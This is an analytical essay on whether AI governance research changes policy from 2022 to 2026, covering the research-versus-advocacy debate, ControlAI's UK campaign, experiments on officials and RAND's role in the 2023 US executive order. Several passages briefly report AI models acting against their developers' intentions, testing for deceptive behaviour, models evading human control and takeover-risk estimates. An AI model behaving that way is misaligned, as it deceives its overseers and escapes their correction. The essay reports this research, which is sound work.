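# Does AI governance research change policy? The doubts, tested against reversals and successes from 2022 to 2026

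## What AI governance research is meant to do

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions and company rules that could steer the development of artificial intelligence. Researchers at universities, think tanks and non-profit institutes publish papers, reports and model texts, mostly in the hope that a government or a company will act on them. Several of the best-known measures in the field have met setbacks. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI, California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047, and the European Union postponed the part of its AI Act that covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products. Sceptics infer that lobbying, competition and elections determine policy, and that another paper changes very little. Defenders reply that someone has to work out what a rule should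 say before anyone can pass it, and that much of a policy may survive a reversal.

The disagreement is about tractability, which is how much progress on a problem one can expect from an added unit of effort. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours scores tractability by the fraction of the remaining problem that would be solved if the effort aimed directly at it doubled. It admits that this is usually the hardest thing to score, because it means predicting the future. For governance research, any such score is a guess. Counterfactual impact is a related measure, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. A paper can recommend exactly the rule that a parliament then passes and still have had no counterfactual impact, if the parliament's own staff already had the same idea.

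AI governance research produces concepts, forecasts, policy options and draft legal text. One concept is "structural risk", the risk of harm that no careless engineer or malicious user causes, such as the urban sprawl that the combustion engine brought. For forecasts of when very capable AI might arrive, the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists many lines of evidence. One is that, if markets are efficient, the level of real interest rates suggests that investors do not expect such AI soon. Policy options are proposals such as requiring a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a very capable model. Draft legal text provides exact wording, for example for the definition of a covered model and the duties of its developer, so that a legislator's staff can paste it into a bill.

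AI governance research is also meant to produce technical tools for enforcement. The EU AI Act obliges developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes a set amount of computation. Yet Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found no method for verifying whether someone is training a large model at all. Researchers are studying one possible remedy, a chip that limits or reports the number of computations it performs.

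According to *Advanced AI Governance*, most research in the field has tried to clarify the problem, and the literature on concrete proposals is less developed. Much of the research therefore proposed nothing that could become law, so counting laws would understate its value. A sceptic could fairly reply that the field spent a lot of its effort on questions policymakers had not asked.

### From paper to working rule

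Papers that propose something are meant to change policy roughly as follows. Someone with influence reads the paper or, more likely, an adviser's summary of it. The idea enters a draft and survives lobbying. A legislature or an executive enacts it, and the next government leaves it in place. An agency then enforces it, which takes staff and instruments as well as legal authority.

The figures below are invented to show how the steps combine. Each percentage in the middle column is the chance that an idea passes that step if it has passed all the earlier ones.

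| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with influence reads the paper | 50% | 50% |
| The idea enters a draft | 20% | 10% |
| The idea survives lobbying | 50% | 5% |
| A legislature or government enacts it | 40% | 2% |
| The next government keeps it | 50% | 1% |
| An agency enforces it | 50% | 0.5% |

No single step looks hopeless, and the product is still one in 200.

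Both camps can use this arithmetic. The three plainly political steps (lobbying, enactment, the next government) multiply to 10%, and on these numbers no paper can do better than that, however good it is. But the other three multiply to 5%, so a proposal that was certain to find a reader, enter a draft and prove enforceable would go from 0.5% to 10%, a twentyfold gain with no change in the politics. This split is too clean, because research can also affect the political steps: a draft that meets industry's objections in advance has better odds against the lobbyists. The table also includes only one attempt per idea, whereas a failed bill can come back the following year.

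The last step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an idea can have all the political support it needs and still fail there. Reuel and colleagues compared official texts from the EU, the US and China with the state of the technology in 2024 and found requirements that nobody knew how to meet in full. For example, the AI Act asks developers of high-risk systems to attend to bias in their data, but researchers have no generally accepted definition of fairness to measure it against. The Act also requires tests of the most capable models, but for many kinds of risk no test existed. More political will would not have produced the missing tests. Research can inform the choice of a fairness definition but cannot settle it, because that choice is partly a value judgement.

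AI governance research can be worth funding even if each paper has only a one in 200 chance of producing a working rule. If each paper costs $100,000, then 200 papers cost $20 million and produce one working rule on average, so the programme pays for itself if that rule is worth more than $20 million. 80,000 Hours scores problems in this way, treating a 10% chance of solving a whole problem like a certain 10% reduction in it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field, described the best philanthropy as a "hits business" and said it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still expects a few of its grants to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

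Failure is hardly evidence against this reasoning. If each of 200 papers has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that they all fail is about 37% (0.995^200). It would take some 600 failures in a row to bring that probability down to around 5%, where bad luck becomes an implausible explanation. There is also no measured success rate to use instead. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, the same funder reported asking several specialists for research on how often philanthropic efforts to change policy succeed. It concluded that it would find only case studies of particular policy changes, not work covering a large number of efforts.

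The 37% chance of ending up with no working rules also assumes that the papers fail independently, which they don't. If one election decides the fifth step for all 200 ideas at once, the average number of working rules stays at one, but the chance of ending up with none rises to about 57%, because half the time the new government undoes everything. If a president revokes an order that contained ideas from ten papers, a critic who counts ten failures has counted one event ten times, and so has an admirer who counted ten successes when the order was signed. The shared risk also gives researchers a reason to place ideas in state law, foreign law and company policy, because a single election cannot undo all of them.

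### How officials use research

The table describes only one way of using research, and Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use social science, thought it was rare. She called it instrumental use, meaning that an official applies a finding directly to a decision. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, her 1979 paper, sets out the conditions for this, according to AcaWiki's summary. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a question that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive before the officials decide, make sense to them and offend no strong political interest. Weiss called the hope that these conditions would routinely be met "wildly optimistic", and thought that the decisions studies did influence were usually narrow and low-level. The National Research Council's *Using Science as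 Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that evidence-based programmes took about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion US budget for non-military discretionary programmes in fiscal 2011, less than 0.2%. There are exceptions to the rarity of direct use, such as the census, whose results determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives by formula.

Much more often, on Weiss's account, research slowly changes how officials think. Conaway, who has spent a career trying to bring research and policy closer together, highlights Weiss's observation that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Concepts spread through informed circles over the years until people use them without knowing where they came from. An official who has learned to ask whether a harm comes from misuse, accident or structure may draft a different rule without citing any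 paper. Oversimplified and mistaken ideas spread the same way, and Weiss remarked that the result could be "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment.

Agencies can also use research as cover, citing a study to justify a decision they have already made or commissioning one to delay a decision. The National Research Council is less pessimistic about this than most scientists because, in its view, opponents find it harder to leave evidence unanswered when an official has argued from it. It also warns that the different uses of research overlap in practice, and that officials themselves probably could not say which use they were making of a study.

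Whether any of this leads to a rule depends heavily on timing. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in a 1984 book. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, problems, policies and politics are three separate streams of activity. The streams occasionally meet in a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention tends to move to the next problem before officials can consider options from scratch, so someone may need to prepare the solution in advance.

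The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have opened such a window. Reuel and colleagues credit it with sharply raising AI's visibility among policymakers, and cite a count of AI-related laws worldwide that rose from one in 2016 to 28 in 2023. On Kingdon's view, the 20% in the table's second row is an average over very different periods, perhaps 2% in a quiet year and 60% just after a scandal (these numbers are also invented). A proposal that has sat unread for three years may therefore still influence policy. This defence has the same weakness as the argument from hits, because one can always say that the window has not opened yet. Proposals also become outdated. A bill has to fit the statutes, agencies and court rulings of its time, so a text drafted for one legislature in one year may need rewriting for the next.

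### Four tests of influence

Researchers and their funders have an interest in claiming credit, and politicians have an interest in claiming that they thought of everything themselves. Four questions help to judge such claims, for the revoked order, the vetoed bill and the delayed Act as much as for rules still in force:

1. Does the rule contain something specific that the research proposed?
2. Can one name the person or document that carried it?
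3. Did the research come first?
4. Would the rule probably have come anyway?

The first test is whether a policy shares an unusual number, definition or duty with the research. Two groups seldom choose the same odd threshold by accident, but a shared wish for safe AI is no evidence of influence. The test is better at detecting direct use, and it will miss most of the slow change in thinking that Weiss considered more common. A shift in the vocabulary of officials and their drafts is the nearest available evidence of that change, but it is weaker.

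A carrier of research might be an adviser who moved from an institute to a ministry, a reply to a public consultation, or a report that a drafter had at hand. The carrier's version may differ a good deal from the original, since people condense and reinterpret research before they use it. A citation alone is poor evidence that research influenced a policy, because policymakers also cite research to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

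The third test takes little work, but it can only rule claims out. It compares the paper's publication date with the date of the first draft containing the idea. A paper published between that draft and the final vote may have helped to defend the rule but did not originate it.

The fourth test measures counterfactual impact, though never with certainty. Useful evidence includes whether other groups were proposing the same thing, whether earlier drafts already contained it, and whether comparable governments without access to the research did something similar. Suppose a rule had a 10% chance of passing with the research and an 8% chance without it. The research then added two percentage points, even if the rule passed and its wording matches the paper line for line. If the same rule would have arrived three years later without the research, those three years also count as impact. Where a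 government has since revoked or weakened the rule, the test has to be repeated for whatever remains, because that part may not have come from the research.

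## The argument that political will, not research, is what is missing

Some advocates accept that research can shape rules but think the field does too much research. They argue that AI governance already has more proposals than it can deliver, that most legislators have never heard the case for any of them, and that hardly anyone has the job of making that case. Jason Green-Lowe made this argument in a series of essays in 2025. Gabriel Alfour published a version of it in February 2026, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published another that July.

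Each of them has led a group that would gain if funders agreed with them. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety audits. He opened his series by asking for donations, without which the group would have to close within 30 days. Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, discloses that he runs a think tank that does this sort of work, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. But they have also attended many meetings that researchers don't, so their reports of what officials know are useful.

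### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He spent a few hours going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn, sorting people by job title and dividing managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He counted only people who seemed to favour some active governance of AI, which excluded the industry's own lobbyists. He also left out government employees, technical safety researchers and most professors. He did not publish the list because many of the organisations prefer to avoid attention, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to ask.

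Outsiders therefore cannot check the total, but they can check how much his exclusions matter. He omitted the ten staff of his own group because he expected them to be looking for other jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 3.1. Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, an institute that mostly studies trends in AI capabilities, raises it to 4.0. Adding the 64 researchers he found at three British organisations instead raises it to 4.8. He also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy. If every researcher spends a tenth of their time on it, and does it half as well as a professional, the ratio falls to about 2.8. The true ratio would be one to one only if he had overlooked about 147 advocates, which seems unlikely after three years of looking for colleagues. Segerie repeats the 3.6 figure, but he takes it from Green-Lowe, so it is still one person's estimate.

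It is much harder to say whether 3.6 is too many. Green-Lowe argues that research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value is multiplied by the number of advocates. A building crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two would be foolish to have one member survey all day. He applies this reasoning at each step of a chain that runs from government action (level zero) to persuading the government (level one), drafting a bill for the persuaders to carry (level two), commenting on someone else's proposal (level three) and general theory (level four). He would put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field's people on drafting, and doubts that anyone should write commentary full-time while there are only about 60 advocates.

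Two toy formulas illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the field's influence equals the number of advocates times the square root of the number of researchers, so that doubling the advocates doubles influence while doubling the researchers adds only 41%. The best split of Green-Lowe's 258 people is then two advocates for each researcher, and moving to it from the present ratio would roughly double the field's influence. If researchers instead count in full and advocates by their square root, the best split is two researchers for each advocate, and moving to it would add only about 6%. Green-Lowe's analogies all assume something like the first formula, but he has no measurements to support it over the second, and the head count alone isn't enough to choose between them.

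The surveyor analogy also leaves out how long a paper stays useful. A surveyor's grid serves one building site, but advocates in many states can use a good legal definition for years. This makes existing research more valuable. It probably makes the next paper less valuable, because advocates still have the old ones to work through, and on this point Green-Lowe seems right. He grants that research deserved priority a decade ago, when the field was new.

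His ranking of research by distance is less convincing. He gives arguing over the size of a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, as an example of level-three work. But the EU AI Act contains such a threshold, and someone had to choose the number. He would presumably reply that such commentary matters only once drafters and advocates are already at work, as they were in Brussels.

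### The orphaned policies

Green-Lowe's best evidence of a backlog is his list of eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had turned into something a decision-maker could sign. In 2020 GovAI, a research institute, suggested that AI companies promise to give away most of the profits from any transformative system, with brackets like those of an income tax. No one had drafted the clause for a company's charter or asked a company to adopt it. In 2021 LawAI, a group of legal researchers, proposed that the US government waive antitrust law so that competing developers could agree on safety standards, but no one had written the waiver letter. Researchers had praised compulsory insurance without saying how much cover a developer should carry. Others had called for an international hotline for AI emergencies without settling who would staff it or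 what the United States should do if China did not answer.

The rest of the list covers strict liability (liability without proof of fault), visas for AI researchers, grants for safety research, limits on autonomous weapons, industry standards, outside researchers' access to models, and monitoring of large computing clusters. Some policies on the list already had some political support. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, had introduced a bill to require location checks on export-controlled chips.

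Many of the missing pieces on this list are research questions, so I find it odd to use the list against research. Green-Lowe asks for someone to estimate the cost of security features on chips, study how past hotlines failed, and find out from actuaries what insurance would cost. He is asking for more specific research, done by people who intend to produce a bill at the end. His own experience shows why that intention matters. While drafting a model law, his group had to decide which department should enforce it, and learned from staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the agency did not regulate and did not want to, which a literature review would probably have missed.

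One commenter thought the backlog was healthy, because some ideas will prove impractical or harmful and most should be dropped before anyone drafts them. The commenter judged only three of the eleven to be robustly good and on the critical path: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and the monitoring of computing power. In the commenter's view, visas might help foreign spies and insurance might make developers careless. Green-Lowe answered that he had no objection to having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, only to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafts, since having an idea should be quick and drafting is slow. His answer is fair, but it understates how long it takes to find out that an idea is bad.

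The Center for AI Policy's own results are the closest thing to a test of Green-Lowe's advice. In under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, he and his colleagues held 406 meetings in Congress and wrote a full model bill. Three congressional offices accepted their edits to draft legislation, which he thinks improved it considerably. None of those bills passed. He blames an unusually unproductive Congress and may well be right, but the same explanation could then apply to the researchers' proposals that Congress ignored.

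Funders also can't simply move money from research to advocacy. Most US research organisations are charities, and tax law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying. The Center for AI Policy had a different tax status that let it lobby freely, but the field's traditional donors declined to keep it going. Green-Lowe says good advocates are usually extroverts with talents that researchers seldom have. He uses this to argue that part-time advocacy by researchers is worth little, but it also weakens his advice that many researchers should change jobs.

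### What policymakers have not heard

Segerie first cites ratings of AI developers' risk management by the organisation SaferAI. Anthropic got the highest score, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already found somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%, so closing that gap required no new ideas. The ratings are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about any company now. Segerie's other example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from ordering the parts of a pathogen. Experts have recommended screening for years and the Trump administration's AI plan mentions it, but it is still not mandatory.

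Segerie estimates how much political will matters using figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies carry on roughly as they are, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%, or roughly half that if the agreement is close to ideal. These are one person's guesses, and using them this way attributes to political will the effect of everything done under the agreement, including the technical research that the slowdown would allow time for.

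Segerie's central claim is that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He bases this on his own meetings in international forums, where at least a third of the policymakers he met did not know that serious people consider it a big problem. Green-Lowe had similar experiences in Washington. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers' staff, and in April 2025 a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Correcting this kind of ignorance does not require new research.

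National legislators are further along. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress (7%) had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI systems, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, more than half of Congress would have done so by late 2027. The trend lends some support to an objection that Segerie considers and rejects, that political will may rise without much help from advocates, though discussing a risk falls far short of voting to reduce it.

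Segerie and his colleagues looked for firmer evidence by searching 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter then had an AI model read every submission for meaning and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie reread 64 flagged submissions and counted about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. His narrow claim that fewer than 1% raise existential risk still holds, but the search for exact words had made loss of control look like a much rarer concern than it was.

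Segerie uses research on persuasion to argue that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. In Broockman and Kalla's experiments on "deep canvassing", ten-minute doorstep conversations with volunteers moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which he translates as a step from somewhat opposed to slightly less opposed. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that funders are wrong to refuse to support a second group because the first already "covers" an institution. He would move from 3.6 researchers per advocate to equal numbers, or even to three advocates per researcher.

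### ControlAI and the lawmakers' signatures

Alfour disagrees with Segerie about how hard persuasion is. He divides the work into getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them and finding something for them to do, and says persuasion is the easiest step because people do not want to die. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. He thinks AI safety organisations keep inventing sophisticated projects partly to avoid the awkwardness of talking plainly about extinction. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 had backed its campaign.

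lgonza and a co-author give a fuller account, comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI's staff supplied some of the data and commented on the draft. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the parliamentary work, starting with no contacts. Of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign, 48.5% then signed a statement that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

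lgonza and the co-author place ControlAI at or near the top of their set for speed, and across all legislatures its rate of about 94 lawmakers a year is indeed high. The picture changes if one counts only members of the House of Commons, who decide most British legislation. The last two columns below are my arithmetic from their figures.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per year | MPs per year per parliamentary worker |
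|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | 12 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI had a much harder subject than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. The People's Pledge began with 61% of the public on its side and a sympathetic press, and Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. ControlAI matched Zero Hour's pace on a subject most MPs had never considered, which is a respectable result and refutes the experts who said that no politician would take up extinction. Alfour also predicted that support would snowball, but the pace had not risen by early May 2026. The campaign gained about eight lawmakers a month from December 2024 to February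 2026, and about five a month after that, though the later period is too short to prove a slowdown.

An MP's signature may be weak evidence of political will. One critic looked up five MPs chosen at random from ControlAI's list and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found nothing, or only something about deepfakes or data centres. The critic also pointed to a parliamentary motion on the dangers of chatbots that 33 MPs had signed, about as many as ControlAI had then collected in the Commons. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things that are critical of AI. Friendly meetings may be weak evidence too. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, Orpheus describes 50 to 70 such meetings in May and June 2023. Orpheus found that Congress had no settled views on AI and that many staffers seemed eager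 to learn, but one reader warned in reply that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

Beyond signatures, ControlAI can point to two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. A cross-party group of MPs tabled the amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when the comparison appeared. The Big Ask, which had a parliamentary staff several times larger than ControlAI's and some 200,000 letter-writers, ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

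ControlAI also mostly briefs people who do not run the government. UK transparency records show that ministers had at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Campaigners have counted a similar imbalance at the European Commission. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, so the number of meetings does not prove undue influence, but it makes three more advocates seem like a small addition.

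### What advocates still need from researchers

All three advocates use research, though perhaps less than researchers would like. The document Alfour shares most in briefings is a short statement on extinction risk, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies, which required no research. Segerie uses an experiment on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models acted against their developers' intentions, in every presentation he gives to policymakers. The one MP whom ControlAI's critic found speaking about superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The research in the last two cases consisted of experiments on AI systems, so these cases show that technical research helps advocates but leave open whether another governance paper would.

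Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that raising alarm without concrete proposals can make matters worse, because alarmed people then join the race or found new companies. He cites OpenAI as an example. Segerie partly agrees but replies that concrete requests now exist, such as enforcing the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagrees more strongly with the advocates. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hurried rules would lock in a mistaken view of the problem, and he distrusts the US government to enforce them well. Segerie traces the dispute to different estimates of the chance of disaster. Someone who puts it near 50% will accept a badly written law rather than delay, while someone who puts it at 1% will want to know more first. Research could change minds about how likely disaster is, but a staffing ratio can't settle that question.

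Advocacy also needs its own evidence base. A lobbyist who broadly agreed with Segerie described a trial by Social Change Lab, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how eleven possible harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. Job loss was the harm people first raised unprompted, but it was one of the least effective at getting them to act. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. If these results hold up, advocates may have opened thousands of conversations with the wrong subject. Segerie wants much more research of this kind, as well as work on how to measure political will, and says he would fund research that proved him wrong. He first planned to call his essay "Political Will, Not Research" but softened the title because some research bears directly on the lack of political will he describes.

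### Experiments on officials

The advocates and their critics mostly argue from experience, but economists have run experiments on whether officials act on research. In the largest, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities in Brazil and reached 2,150 municipalities in two separate trials.

The first trial tested whether 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities wanted research and believed it. Each estimated how much a programme for small children would raise test scores in their own town, and could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and officials offered tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study had a larger sample, but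 about a quarter did not change their estimates. On average, officials showed no tendency to accept only news that confirmed what they already thought. Hjort and colleagues cite similar findings by Vivalt and Coville and others that policy professionals revise their beliefs substantially when they see evidence.

The second trial measured whether municipalities adopted a policy. At a convention in Brasília, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters, went through the studies showing that they work, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9%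 of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of being invited was roughly four points.

A ten-point effect from a 45-minute talk is large. The studies already existed, the oldest for two decades, yet two-thirds of the control group were still not sending letters. The trial added a trusted organisation and someone to explain the findings, which is close to what Green-Lowe means by advocacy. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well. The experiment therefore shows that telling officials about research can change policy, but not how much of the change came from the research.

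Results from the United States are more discouraging. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. DellaVigna and colleagues asked the 67 city departments that had run the trials which changes they had kept. These departments had chosen to take part, had produced the evidence themselves, and faced lower barriers to adoption than most governments do, yet they adopted a tested change in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

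The strength of the evidence hardly predicted which changes cities adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, notes that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose estimated effect was negative, almost the same as the overall rate. The strongest predictor was whether the trial had altered an existing letter or introduced a new one. Cost does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They blame organisational inertia, because a change to last year's letter carries over into this year's, while a new letter needs someone to remember it. The researchers and practitioners they surveyed had predicted that evidence would matter more than it did.

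Those cities had evidence and faced no opposition, so they lacked neither research nor political will. Having a place for the change in their existing routine helped. In legislation, the nearest equivalent is a bill that will pass anyway. The UK amendment on emergency shutdowns was attached to a government bill, and Green-Lowe submitted fifteen proposals for the annual US defence and budget bills, which he describes as essentially the only two that Congress must pass each year. Someone has to write text that fits such a bill and get it included, so this finding doesn't clearly favour either profession.

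### When the rule has rich opponents

Reminder letters to taxpayers are among the easiest policies to adopt. They cost little, bring in money within months, and face no opposition from a wealthy industry. A mayor in Brazil can order them without asking a legislature. A rule that makes AI developers submit to audits costs powerful companies money, needs many people's consent, and succeeds by preventing harm that voters never see. Its supporters cannot run a trial in which half the world's governments regulate and half do not. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for more expensive and demanding policies.

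I expect information to have a smaller effect on contested rules, mainly because opponents bring information too. A mayor at the convention heard one presenter, while a legislator considering an AI bill may hear a researcher once and company representatives every week, each with their own studies. However, many officials know so little about AI that they could learn more from a first briefing than the mayors learned about taxes from the Brazilian session.

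Because a bill needs a majority, the same gain in support can also be decisive or make almost no difference, depending on how much support the bill already has. Suppose 100 members vote independently on a bill. If a campaign raises each member's chance of voting yes from 32% to 42%, as the session in Brasília did for reminder letters, the chance of reaching 51 votes rises from almost zero to about 4%. If the campaign raises each member's chance from 45% to 55%, the chance of passing rises from about 13% to 82%. Real legislators follow their parties, so the true figures would differ.

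Events can move that starting point faster than any campaign. Segerie concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risk than all the civil society groups together. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals after a series of cyber incidents raised fears of developers losing control of their models. The attention may not spread far beyond the event that caused it. When Segerie met ministers' advisers after Mythos, they had become more interested in cyberattacks, but their interest went no further, and some still asked him whether it was all hype.

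## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, so the president can only use powers already granted by the Constitution or existing laws. The 36-page order covered workers, privacy and civil rights as well as safety. Most of what AI governance researchers had asked for was in section 4.

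The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that could, for example, automate cyberattacks, evade human control or help amateurs make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour.

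Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used training computation as a proxy for capability. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

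The order gave no one the power to stop a release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, which it had 270 days to do, companies only had to report whatever tests they had chosen to run. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Other agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure every year, and the White House budget office had to issue rules for the government's own use of AI.

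### RAND's part in the drafting

Six weeks before the signing, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals. RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and Alstott had previously worked on technology policy at the White House. The table compares his proposals, from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), with the order.

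| Alstott's proposal | Nearest provision of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; planned identity checks cover foreign customers only |
| Developers keep models above 10^26 operations secure | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security they have |
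| Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their own test results |
| Companies and government share safety problems under a legal safe harbour | Companies report to the government |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | Federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework |
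| Sellers screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework |

The subjects match closely, but the order is weaker in nearly every row. It mostly replaced duties to act with duties to report. Even its cluster threshold, 10^20 operations a second, was looser. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, ten times Alstott's figure.

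The fullest public account of RAND's role comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a September letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, Cruz (2024) demanded RAND's records. According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House with the order. Politico then reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and Fox News quoted RAND as saying that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible if his staff did the drafting. Both Cruz and RAND accept that RAND contributed, though Cruz had reason to exaggerate its part and RAND to play it down.

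Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order does address all six topics, but it leaves out the most restrictive proposal, which was to hold back unsafe models.

### The objection to RAND's funding

Cruz said that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year. The foundation's records show two grants adding up to that amount, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million, and the second, made in the same month as the order, was $10.5 million (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). Matheny was also one of the five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic. Cruz argued that RAND had helped write rules that would protect established AI companies from competitors.

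Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of these companies. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper obtained records showing that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave that centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, under a law meant for such loans of staff. Buchanan says that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people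 who already agree with them.

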